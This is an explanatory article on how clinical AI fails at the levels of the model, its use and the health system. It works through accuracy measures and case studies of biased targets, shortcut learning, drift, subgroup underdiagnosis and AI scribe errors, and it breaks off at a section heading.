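# How clinical AI fails in the model, in its use and in the health system, and how the failures combine

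## What a clinical AI failure is, and the three levels at which it can occur

Clinical AI is machine-learning software whose output is used in patient care. Its developers fitted it to many past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Most clinical AI tools are risk scores, image readers or language models. A risk score turns recorded data into a probability. On a hospital ward, it may use pulse, temperature and blood results to recalculate every hour how likely each patient is to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and page a nurse when the probability rises. An image reader interprets a picture or scan, such as a photograph of the retina in a diabetes clinic, and sorts patients into those who need an eye specialist and those who can return next year. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from what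 is said in a consultation, while an advice tool might comment on the antibiotic a doctor is about to prescribe.

An output from any of these systems can affect a patient only when somebody acts on it or fails to, so errors and their consequences need separate terms. A hazard is a condition that could injure a patient. A near miss is an event that is intercepted before it causes injury. Harm is an actual injury, or an actual delay or denial of care. Suppose an AI scribe drafts "50 mg" where the doctor said "5 mg". The error is a hazard while it remains in the record. It is a near miss if a pharmacist queries the dose, and it causes harm if the patient takes the tablets and collapses.

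Patient-safety bodies do not always classify events in the same way. *Patient Safety Definitions*, a briefing from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), uses one term, "patient safety incident", for both events that could have caused unnecessary harm and events that did. Its example is a nurse who gives a patient the wrong medicine, which the patient recognises and refuses. For clinical AI, the two need separate names because so much of the evidence does not show what happened to the patient. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) points out that controlled studies often use written cases, and that retrospective audits commonly end with the model's output or the clinician's decision.

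Figures from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarise without giving the model's version, show why the distinction between hazard and injury matters. Clinicians there had an advice tool built on a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, or 7.8%, which is a hazard rate and not an injury rate. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes and 48 did not. The reviewers also found 118 consultations in which an existing risk was fully mitigated. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse event to the tool, though a trial of that size could still miss a rare injury.

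A correct output can still be unsafe. Suppose an image reader correctly identifies 300 people with diabetic eye disease in a month, but the district's eye clinic can see only 100. The patient whose sight is most at risk may wait behind people with milder disease. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, the same result can come from an interface that encourages people to rely too heavily on the software, or a rollout that leaves checking to clinicians who have no time for it. A failure can also occur without any output. In *Defining health information technology-related errors*, Sittig and Singh count it as an error when the technology is unavailable, as well as when it malfunctions or somebody uses it incorrectly.

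### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag. Both start from patients whose diagnosis is already known. A nurse who sees an alert doesn't yet know the diagnosis, so she needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This value depends heavily on how common the disease is among the patients she sees.

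Take a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run it on 1,000 patients in two different places.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| False flags (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| All flags | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

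Written as a formula, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The software is identical in both columns. A hospital might buy it because of its results in a specialist clinic, where one patient in ten had the disease, and then use it on general wards, where one in fifty does. The share of alerts that are false would rise from about one in two to about six in seven. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, since ward patients may have milder or different illness. The example keeps them constant to isolate the effect of prevalence.

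Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the software raises an alert or recommends action when the score is above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones, so any pair of sensitivity and specificity figures applies to one threshold, and a buyer can infer little from it about performance at another.

Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare models without fixing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

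The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If every predicted risk were halved, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 40% would be given a risk of 20%. The model would no longer be calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks would not agree with the observed risks. In a calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the event. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a model that assigned every patient the average risk would be well calibrated across the whole group but no help in deciding whom to see first.

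### Three levels and two tests

Even a full set of these figures describes only the software, which is one of the three levels at which clinical AI fails.

- **Model failure.** The output is wrong, incomplete or misleadingly confident for the patient it is about. An image reader passes a scan with a visible tumour.
- **Interaction failure.** A person accepts a wrong output, rejects or overlooks a right one, or misunderstands what it means. A doctor reads "no abnormality detected" as "healthy", when the software looks for only a limited set of conditions.
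- **System failure.** Workflow, staffing, data feeds, purchasing, regulation or monitoring makes the use of the AI unsafe, whatever the quality of a single output. The laboratory changes its units and nobody tells the team that runs the risk score.

Interaction needs its own level because the same software can fail differently depending on who uses it. The best support for this comes from outside medicine. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, into 12 kinds of breakdown. All 12 occurred both where people took part in every step and where the software ran largely alone. How much a person could know, see, stop or undo varied with the arrangement, and whoever deploys the agent sets those limits.

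Many events involve more than one level, so an investigator needs a test for deciding which levels to count. Under the fault test, the investigator asks whether a part fell short of what the design relied on it to do. "The design" means the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures as its makers intended it to run. Under the prevention test, the investigator asks whether changing that part would have stopped the event.

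The prevention test is nearly useless by itself because it would find failures at more than one level whenever a wrong output led to harm. A perfect clinician would have noticed the error, so there is an interaction failure. A hospital with unlimited money would have had a second specialist check every output, so there is also a system failure. "Compound failure" would then cover almost everything, and the label would not help anyone decide what to repair.

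Accident analysts have dealt with the idea of a perfect human before. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) re-examined the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The car's designers had not given it emergency braking for imminent collisions, and they assumed that the operator would step in. The operator was looking down, away from the road, for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg's life, and an investigation that asked only whether a person could have prevented the crash could have stopped there. But Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, had no routine check on their attention, and had built its safety case on moment-by-moment human vigilance, which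 Macrae calls inherently unreliable.

By the fault test, the operator still fell short, because the design relied on her to watch the road. Falling short in this sense does not imply blame. The company also fell short, because its design required attention that people cannot sustain for hours. The same reasoning applies to a clinician who is expected to check hundreds of AI outputs in a shift.

The two tests work best together. The investigator uses the fault test to identify the parts that fell short, then the prevention test to remove those whose shortfall made no difference. If a hospital skipped an audit of its risk score, but the audit was not due until a month after the patient died, the lapse was a fault but did not contribute to the death. An event is a compound failure when parts at two or more levels each fell short of what the design relied on and each shortfall contributed. Applying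 the prevention test to one part at a time can miss such a failure. Suppose a network fault blocks an alert on the same night that the nurse has left her pager in a drawer. Fixing either problem alone would have changed nothing, so the test wrongly rules out both. The investigator has to consider what would have happened if both had been fixed.

A harder objection is that nobody may have written down what the design relied on. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the action is wrong although no single component appears to have failed. The same could happen in a hospital with a withdrawn dosing guideline. The fault test gives a result only once somebody asks whose job it was to remove old documents from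 the library. It is a system failure whether a named person fell short in that job or nobody had been given it. Pan and colleagues conclude more generally that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

A model with 80% sensitivity misses one sick patient in five. Each miss is a model failure, even though misses are expected, because the output is wrong for that patient. A clinic can provide for misses by telling patients with a negative result to return if symptoms persist. If it closes the file instead, there is also a system failure, because the clinic has relied on the model to be right every time despite published figures showing that it would not be.

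### An accurate model with a badly chosen threshold

In the general-ward example, 2% of 1,000 patients have the disease and the model raises 114 alerts. A hospital committee, worried about the four sick patients the model misses, lowers the threshold, which raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 60%. The model now flags 19 of the 20 sick patients and 392 of the well ones, for a total of 411 alerts with a positive predictive value just under 5%. The change adds three true detections and 294 false alarms. The response team can see about 120 patients, and one of the 19 correctly flagged patients waits too long and deteriorates.

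The model's AUROC and calibration are unchanged, and it correctly gave this patient a high score, so it performed as the design required. The response team worked through its list as fast as anyone could have expected. The committee was responsible for matching the threshold to the numbers of sick patients and staff, but did not do so. The fault test therefore places the event at the system level.

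The prevention test gives a different result. The patient would have been spared the delay by a better threshold, a model that separated sick from well without error, or a team that could assess 411 people in the time available for 120. By this test, the failure occurred at all three levels, although only one part fell short. The event would be compound if a nurse who had already seen 300 false alarms had dismissed this patient's alert unread, because a person would then have overlooked a correct output, adding an interaction failure to the system failure.

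Classification is harder when the vendor seals the threshold inside the product and the hospital receives only "refer" or "do not refer". The 392 false flags are still a system-level failure, because a vendor's choice of threshold belongs to that level just as a hospital committee's does. Sebin and Karaman Sebin lean towards treating such errors as model failures, since they list badly aligned thresholds under the behaviour of the AI. A healthcare manager whom Macrae (2024) interviewed in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* took the other view, that algorithms give a likelihood and "it's up to humans to define that threshold". The manager's view is the better guide to classification because, although the flags are wrong for the patients they concern, the fault is in the vendor's choice of cut-off, and fixing it means changing a setting, with no retraining.

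### Other ways to divide the same ground

*A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, which Sittig and Singh published in 2010, predates most hospital purchases of AI. "Sociotechnical" means that people and technology form one system and need to be studied together. The model has eight dimensions: hardware and software; clinical content, meaning the text, numbers and images that the software handles; the human–computer interface; people; workflow and communication; the organisation's internal policies and culture; external rules; and measurement and monitoring. The bad threshold involves at least five of these, from the setting in the software to the absence of anyone counting alerts. The three-level division groups purchasing, staffing, regulation and monitoring under "system", whereas the eight dimensions usefully separate problems that different people own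 and have to fix.

However, an analyst can fill in all eight dimensions without learning which part fell short or what happened first, because the dimensions are, in Sittig and Singh's words, "not independent, sequential or hierarchical". Meeks, Takian and colleagues applied both the eight-dimension model and a simpler three-phase scheme to interviews from a 30-month study of electronic records in 12 English hospitals. The three phases are safe technology, safe use of technology, and use of technology to improve safety. The first two correspond closely to the model and interaction levels. The third is an aim and has no corresponding kind of failure.

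Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also uses three levels, but they are governance, organisation and individual, with no separate level for the model. His scheme separates the regulator from the hospital, which "system failure" does not, but it is less useful for asking whether the software was wrong. That question matters because, as Choudhury himself points out, an error in an AI system can spread across a whole health service before any clinician identifies it, whereas one clinician's mistakes affect only that clinician's patients.

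Macrae's framework looks for earlier causes than any of these. From 48 public reports on the Uber crash, he drew five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and do not know) and cultural. He later tested them on healthcare in 40 interviews with 35 developers, clinicians, managers, regulators and other experts in England. The fault test traces the bad threshold to the committee but no further, while Macrae offers reasons why a committee might choose so badly. Under "performative production", an organisation pursues a narrow public metric that does not represent underlying safety, for example if the hospital wanted to advertise a 95% detection rate. Under "learning lag", operations grow faster than the organisation's capacity to learn from them, so nobody notices the queue.

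The five sources overlap, so an event can be hard to assign to just one. Macrae puts the muting of warning signals under technology, for instance, even though an interviewee insisted that people set the threshold. The evidence is also narrow. The original framework comes from one car crash, and Macrae describes it as provisional. The interviews ran from August 2019 to August 2021, before language models reached everyday clinical work, and image-reading AI was the common point of reference.

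The newest scheme, from September 2026, follows the event itself. Sebin and Karaman Sebin trace risk through five stages:

1. An upstream vulnerability, such as unrepresentative data or a poorly chosen prediction target.
2. AI behaviour, such as a misclassification, an omission or false confidence.
3. Human-workflow mediation, in which people accept, question, delay, ignore or verify the output.
4. A decision or system effect, such as a changed test, referral or discharge, or a longer queue.
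5. Downstream harm.

Each stage has a gate, where the organisation measures something and can intervene. At the fourth gate, for example, the organisation tracks waiting times and can raise the threshold, add staff, restrict the tool's use or withdraw it. Unlike the other schemes, this one records how far an error travelled. It separates the Kenyan recommendations that never reached the notes from those that did, and counts injury separately from both.

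A sequence of stages is less useful for locating fault. The bad threshold appears at stage two as a property of the AI and again at stage four as an overloaded clinic, so one committee's decision looks like two problems. The pathway also defines harm more broadly than injury, delay or denial of care. It includes privacy breaches and burdens on staff heavy enough to degrade care, so counts of harm under the two definitions will not match. Sebin and Karaman Sebin chose their literature by judgement, without a systematic search, and nobody has yet tested prospectively whether hospitals that install the five gates injure fewer patients.

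## Predictive models that misjudge the patient

In the general-ward example, the model ranked patients well, but the threshold a committee chose caused problems. Other models give patients the wrong scores. Their developers may have trained them to predict the wrong thing, or the models may depend on a cue unrelated to disease. Patients and medical practice may have changed since training. The errors may also fall mostly on one group of patients, so an average across all patients hides them.

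Hospitals can look for these problems before launch. In local validation, staff run the model on the hospital's own past records and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. A subgroup audit repeats the comparison separately for groups such as women and older people. In silent running, the software scores current patients but clinicians do not see the scores, so the hospital can count alerts and errors without putting anyone at risk. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend all three checks. Each compares scores with recorded outcomes, so none can be more accurate than those records.

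### Predicting cost in place of illness

Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called the target. A target is wrong when it differs from what the decision depends on, and differs more for some patients than for others. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing to the people who will be sickest next year. Its database records spending but has no direct measure of sickness, so the developer trains the model to predict spending. People who are ill but receive little care cost little, so the model gives them low scores and the hospital offers the extra nursing to other patients.

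*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented racial bias in a commercial product used across the United States. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year. Health systems used the product to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. It used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

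The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the target and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check whether patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

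However, the score was close to fair as a forecast of spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate their illness. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and child care, as well as lower trust in doctors and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

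To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment and corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores. When a place goes to a healthier patient, a sicker one goes without care, so the result is evidence of harm, not just a risk of it. The study did not estimate how many people became sicker as a result.

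The model was well calibrated for cost in both groups, so local validation, a subgroup audit and silent running would all have missed this gap if they had used cost as the outcome. A separate measure of need exposed it. Even that measure probably understates the gap, because a condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target, and tested them on patients not used in training. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

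| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Retraining the model to predict a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is a large effect given that the inputs and training method stayed the same, but the test used past records and came before any rollout.

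Cost was an understandable target because the programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used tools. As the table shows, a model trained on illness identifies less of the future spending than one trained on cost. But care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost would have been a better target even for saving money. The error is a failure of the model because correcting a wrong target requires retraining, whereas a badly set threshold can be changed without it.

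### Recognising the hospital in place of the disease

A model with a suitable target may still fail because of shortcut learning, in which its output depends on a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Such a model does well only where the correlation holds.

The standard example is a chest X-ray model from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), described in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a DenseNet-121 neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on images from the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of NIH images and 1.0% of Indiana images. Many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling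 software there counted even a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a positive case.

The model's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on each training hospital's images alone than on the combined set, reaching 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks images only by hospital, and measured an AUROC of 0.861. The rule scores this well because about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. The AUROC is calculated from pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. In about 73% of random pairs, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital,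 and the rule gets half credit for a tie. The total is about 0.86.

A network can easily identify the hospital from the image. The researchers trained a second network to do this, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped, but most regions of the image were enough by themselves, so cropping out the markers would not have solved the problem.

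To test whether the pneumonia model relied on this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The model looked better in internal tests but did worse elsewhere when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis.

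The difference would matter in a clinic because, at a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, the original model would also have flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 images without pneumonia. This hazard appeared in a test, and no patient's care depended on the model. With only 39 cases, the Indiana figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

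Testing the model on images held back from the training hospitals, as is usual, would miss the shortcut. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) argues that no single institution could have found it through internal validation, and that comparison between sites detected it. A hospital that buys a model from elsewhere is better placed, because the model was not trained on its records and local validation therefore serves as an outside test. However, shortcuts can also exist within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency-department X-rays without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Calculating the AUROC separately for each department and scanner would prevent the network from scoring higher by recognising the scanner.

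Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing a model on another hospital's patients doesn't expose them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many training X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A model that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung will score well wherever doctors use tubes, but it could miss a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. Testing the model only on untreated patients would reveal this failure.

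Balancing the training data closed the gap between the familiar hospitals and the new one, but the network trained on all the unbalanced images still did better in Indiana, reaching 0.815 against 0.732 for the balanced one. This was probably because it had several times as many images to learn from. Developers who balance by discarding data may lose more accuracy than they gain.

### Patients and practice that change after training

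Distribution shift is a difference in patients, equipment or practice between a model's training data and the setting where it is now used. The inputs can change, as when telephone appointments replace in-person visits. The outcome can become rarer or more common. The relation between inputs and outcome can also change, for example when a new treatment lowers the risk associated with an abnormal blood test. Moving the software to another hospital can cause a shift. Michigan Medicine tested Epic's sepsis model on its own patients and found that it ranked them less accurately than Epic had reported. A shift can also build up at one site over time, and researchers call the resulting decline in performance "drift".

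The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score every week for veterans in its primary-care service. Version 2.5 estimated the chance that a veteran would die or enter hospital within 90 days, then converted this into a percentile. The VA trained it on data from 2016 and introduced it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the original formula to about 5.5 million veterans each year and treated the top tenth as high-risk. The table shows their results, with accuracy calculated from their counts of correct classifications.

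| Scores from December of | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died or entered hospital within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 18.4% | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| False positives, as a share of all veterans | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Accuracy (all correct classifications) | 89.9% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |

Between 2016 and 2020, the positive predictive value fell by 4 percentage points, and Kolla and colleagues estimate that the change added 18,288 false positives. Accuracy stayed the same because it mostly reflects the large majority of veterans who are correctly left unflagged. The AUROC was also stable, so an administrator monitoring only accuracy or AUROC would not have seen the problem.

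Most of the fall comes from the lower prevalence, because a percentile threshold flags a tenth of veterans however healthy they are. In both years the score caught about 48% of the veterans who later died or entered hospital, so it ranked patients about as well as before. But among the veterans with the highest predicted risks, its probabilities no longer matched the actual rates of death and admission. That mismatch is a model failure for those patients, whereas the people who run the programme chose the percentile threshold.

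Kolla and colleagues link the drift chiefly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how often veterans visited clinics, had blood tests and stayed in hospital. They found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. But the largest drop in the table came between the scores of December 2018 and December 2019. The 90-day outcomes for the later scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning in the United States, so something else probably contributed. The VA had begun using the score between those two Decembers, and care prompted by a high score may prevent the admission it predicted.

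A simple way to detect this kind of drift is to divide the number of observed events by the number the model predicted. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes a monthly check of this kind on a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For the VA score, the average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, while the observed rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. The ratio therefore fell from about 1.0 to 0.8, a change that was not apparent from accuracy or the AUROC.

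The drift also affected a measure of care quality. The VA tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. That share was steady, at 2.9% in 2018 and 2.8% in 2020, but the group of people it described changed. Among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. The visits may still have helped them, so these figures are not counts of wasted care, and the study did not measure injuries.

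The lightest repair is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks and leaves the model alone. One common method, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of the risk, ln(p / (1 − p)):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Analysts choose a and b so that predictions match recent outcomes. With a = −0.3 and b = 1, a predicted risk of 20% becomes about 16%. As long as b is positive, patients keep the same ranking, so recalibration would do little for the VA's high-risk list, because the same veterans would remain in the top tenth, with the same share of false positives. Recalibration does help when staff act on the probability itself or when an alert depends on a fixed level of risk.

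Kolla and colleagues also removed the inputs that had shifted and retrained the model on the 2016 data, but this did not reduce the drift on any measure. They recommend retraining on new data when changes are large and lasting. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a long-running study of models for acute kidney injury in which updating improved performance, although the amount of drift varied. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes another VA model, which the VA uses to compare death rates between hospitals. The VA already recalibrates it every year to keep up with changes in diagnosis, coding and treatment.

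### Errors that an average hides

A subgroup error is an error rate that is substantially higher in one group of patients than in others. Suppose a model misses 10% of the 900 sick patients in one group and 40% of the 100 in another. It misses 130 of the 1,000 overall, or 13%, and a buyer who sees only the overall rate has no reason to suspect that it is 40% in the smaller group.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such gaps in models that read chest X-rays. They trained models on each of three public collections and on all three combined, 707,626 X-rays in total. Average AUROCs ranged from 0.805 to 0.859. The researchers focused on one output, "no finding", which amounts to calling the patient healthy. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of people with an abnormality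 who received "no finding". If a hospital used this output to decide whom a doctor sees first, these patients would go to the back of the queue.

In the largest single collection, MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Healthy people in the same groups were less often labelled as ill, whereas a model that was simply less precise for these groups would have made more errors of both kinds.

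The pattern did not hold in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. However, the test set contained only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the NIH centre's population is unusual because it admits patients selectively, for research.

The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study, tested a model that learns from images and text together. On MIMIC, its underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20%. Both studies tested models on stored images, so they show a risk of delayed diagnosis but don't measure how many diagnoses were delayed.

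A subgroup audit detects these gaps, but which group fares worse depends on the measure. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 young patients and 700 of 1,000 old patients are ill. The software wrongly clears 30 of the ill young patients (30%) and 105 of the ill old patients (15%), so by this measure the young fare worse. It also correctly clears 810 healthy young patients and 210 healthy old ones. An all-clear is therefore wrong for 30 of 840 young patients (4%) and 105 of 315 old patients (33%), and by that measure the old fare worse. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found such a reversal in their data, where an all-clear was more reliable for women and younger patients.

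No adjustment can remove every gap of this kind. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a mathematical result that a model cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration across groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or a disease that is equally common in each group. For software that decides who waits, the underdiagnosis rate is the better measure, because it counts the sick people whom the software sends away.

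Errors in the labels also make the audit less reliable. Software had extracted most of the diagnoses in these collections from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for all groups. Doctors also underdiagnose some of the same groups. If a report misses disease in a Black patient, the model learns to classify the image as normal, and the audit counts that result as correct. As with the cost target, finding the error would require an independent measure of illness, such as a second reading by specialists or the patient's later course.

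One proposed fix is to use a separate threshold for each group, which needs no retraining. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that race and ethnicity have unclear boundaries, and that overlapping groups multiply the number of thresholds needed. Where the groups' curves of sensitivity against false positives do not cross, equalising both error rates would mean deliberately making the model worse for some patients. The researchers doubt that this is ethically acceptable in medicine, and their doubt seems justified when the worse results do not benefit the other group.

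Small numbers of patients make it harder to measure a model's errors in a group and to correct them. If a hospital finds that its software missed 10 of 40 ill patients in some group, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 40%. This finding is enough to justify pooling records with other hospitals, but it is too imprecise to use for setting a threshold.

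## Generative models that invent, omit or give unsafe advice

Generated text is harder to correct and check than a risk score. If a risk score raises too many false alarms, a hospital can change the threshold, and it can compare each score with what later happened to the patient. A language model builds text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a clinical note contains dozens of statements, each of which can be right or wrong. No single score covers the whole note, so the hospital has no threshold to adjust. Errors read as fluently as correct statements, and the model can turn an inaudible answer on a recording into a complete sentence. If the model leaves something out, the note still looks ordinary to a reader who was not in the room.

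Errors in such text fall into four kinds. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes examples of three that Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, collected from the National Health Service (NHS). Fabrication adds a statement with no basis in the consultation, the record or medical evidence. One AI scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. Omission leaves out something the reader needs, such as a consultant's instruction that a patient should get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Distortion changes something that was said or written. One scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result that read "null demyelination", and the patient then heard that they had a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.

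An unsafe recommendation is advice that would put the patient at avoidable risk if followed, even if every fact in it is correct. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly identified that a severely obese woman's contraceptive pill would be less effective. It then recommended stopping the pill before discussing an alternative, which would have left her without contraception in the meantime.

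### Errors in notes from three AI scribes

The Healthwatch cases show that scribe errors reach patients, but a collection of cases cannot show how often errors occur. In *One note in three* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tried to measure the error rate by running three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One scribe produced two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in all.

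Claude Opus 5 checked every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of error on each of 11 passes and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 were then each given the note and the full transcript and told to reject any candidate they could defensibly refute. GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. This process confirmed 618 findings, but many were the same mistake found on different passes. Grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors by one method and between 352 and 529 by another.

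Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one confirmed failure. The scribes had no access to patient records, whereas a scribe connected to a clinic's system often receives the patient's name, sex and appointment date. The rate falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are not counted.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation the doctor specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. Another note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on that note might withhold aspirin from somebody having a heart attack.

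Some errors came from the format of the note. One product accounted for all 53 findings in which the note left out a diagnosis the doctor had stated aloud. The other two recorded physical examinations after telephone consultations. In a rarer failure, a clinician mistakenly proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected it to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the thumb splint as treatment given.

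All of these are hazards rather than actual harms, because no real patient took part. Clinicians also had no chance to correct the notes before they entered a record. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes of the same consultations for comparison, so their results cannot show whether AI scribes make more errors than doctors.

### How the review standard changes the error rate

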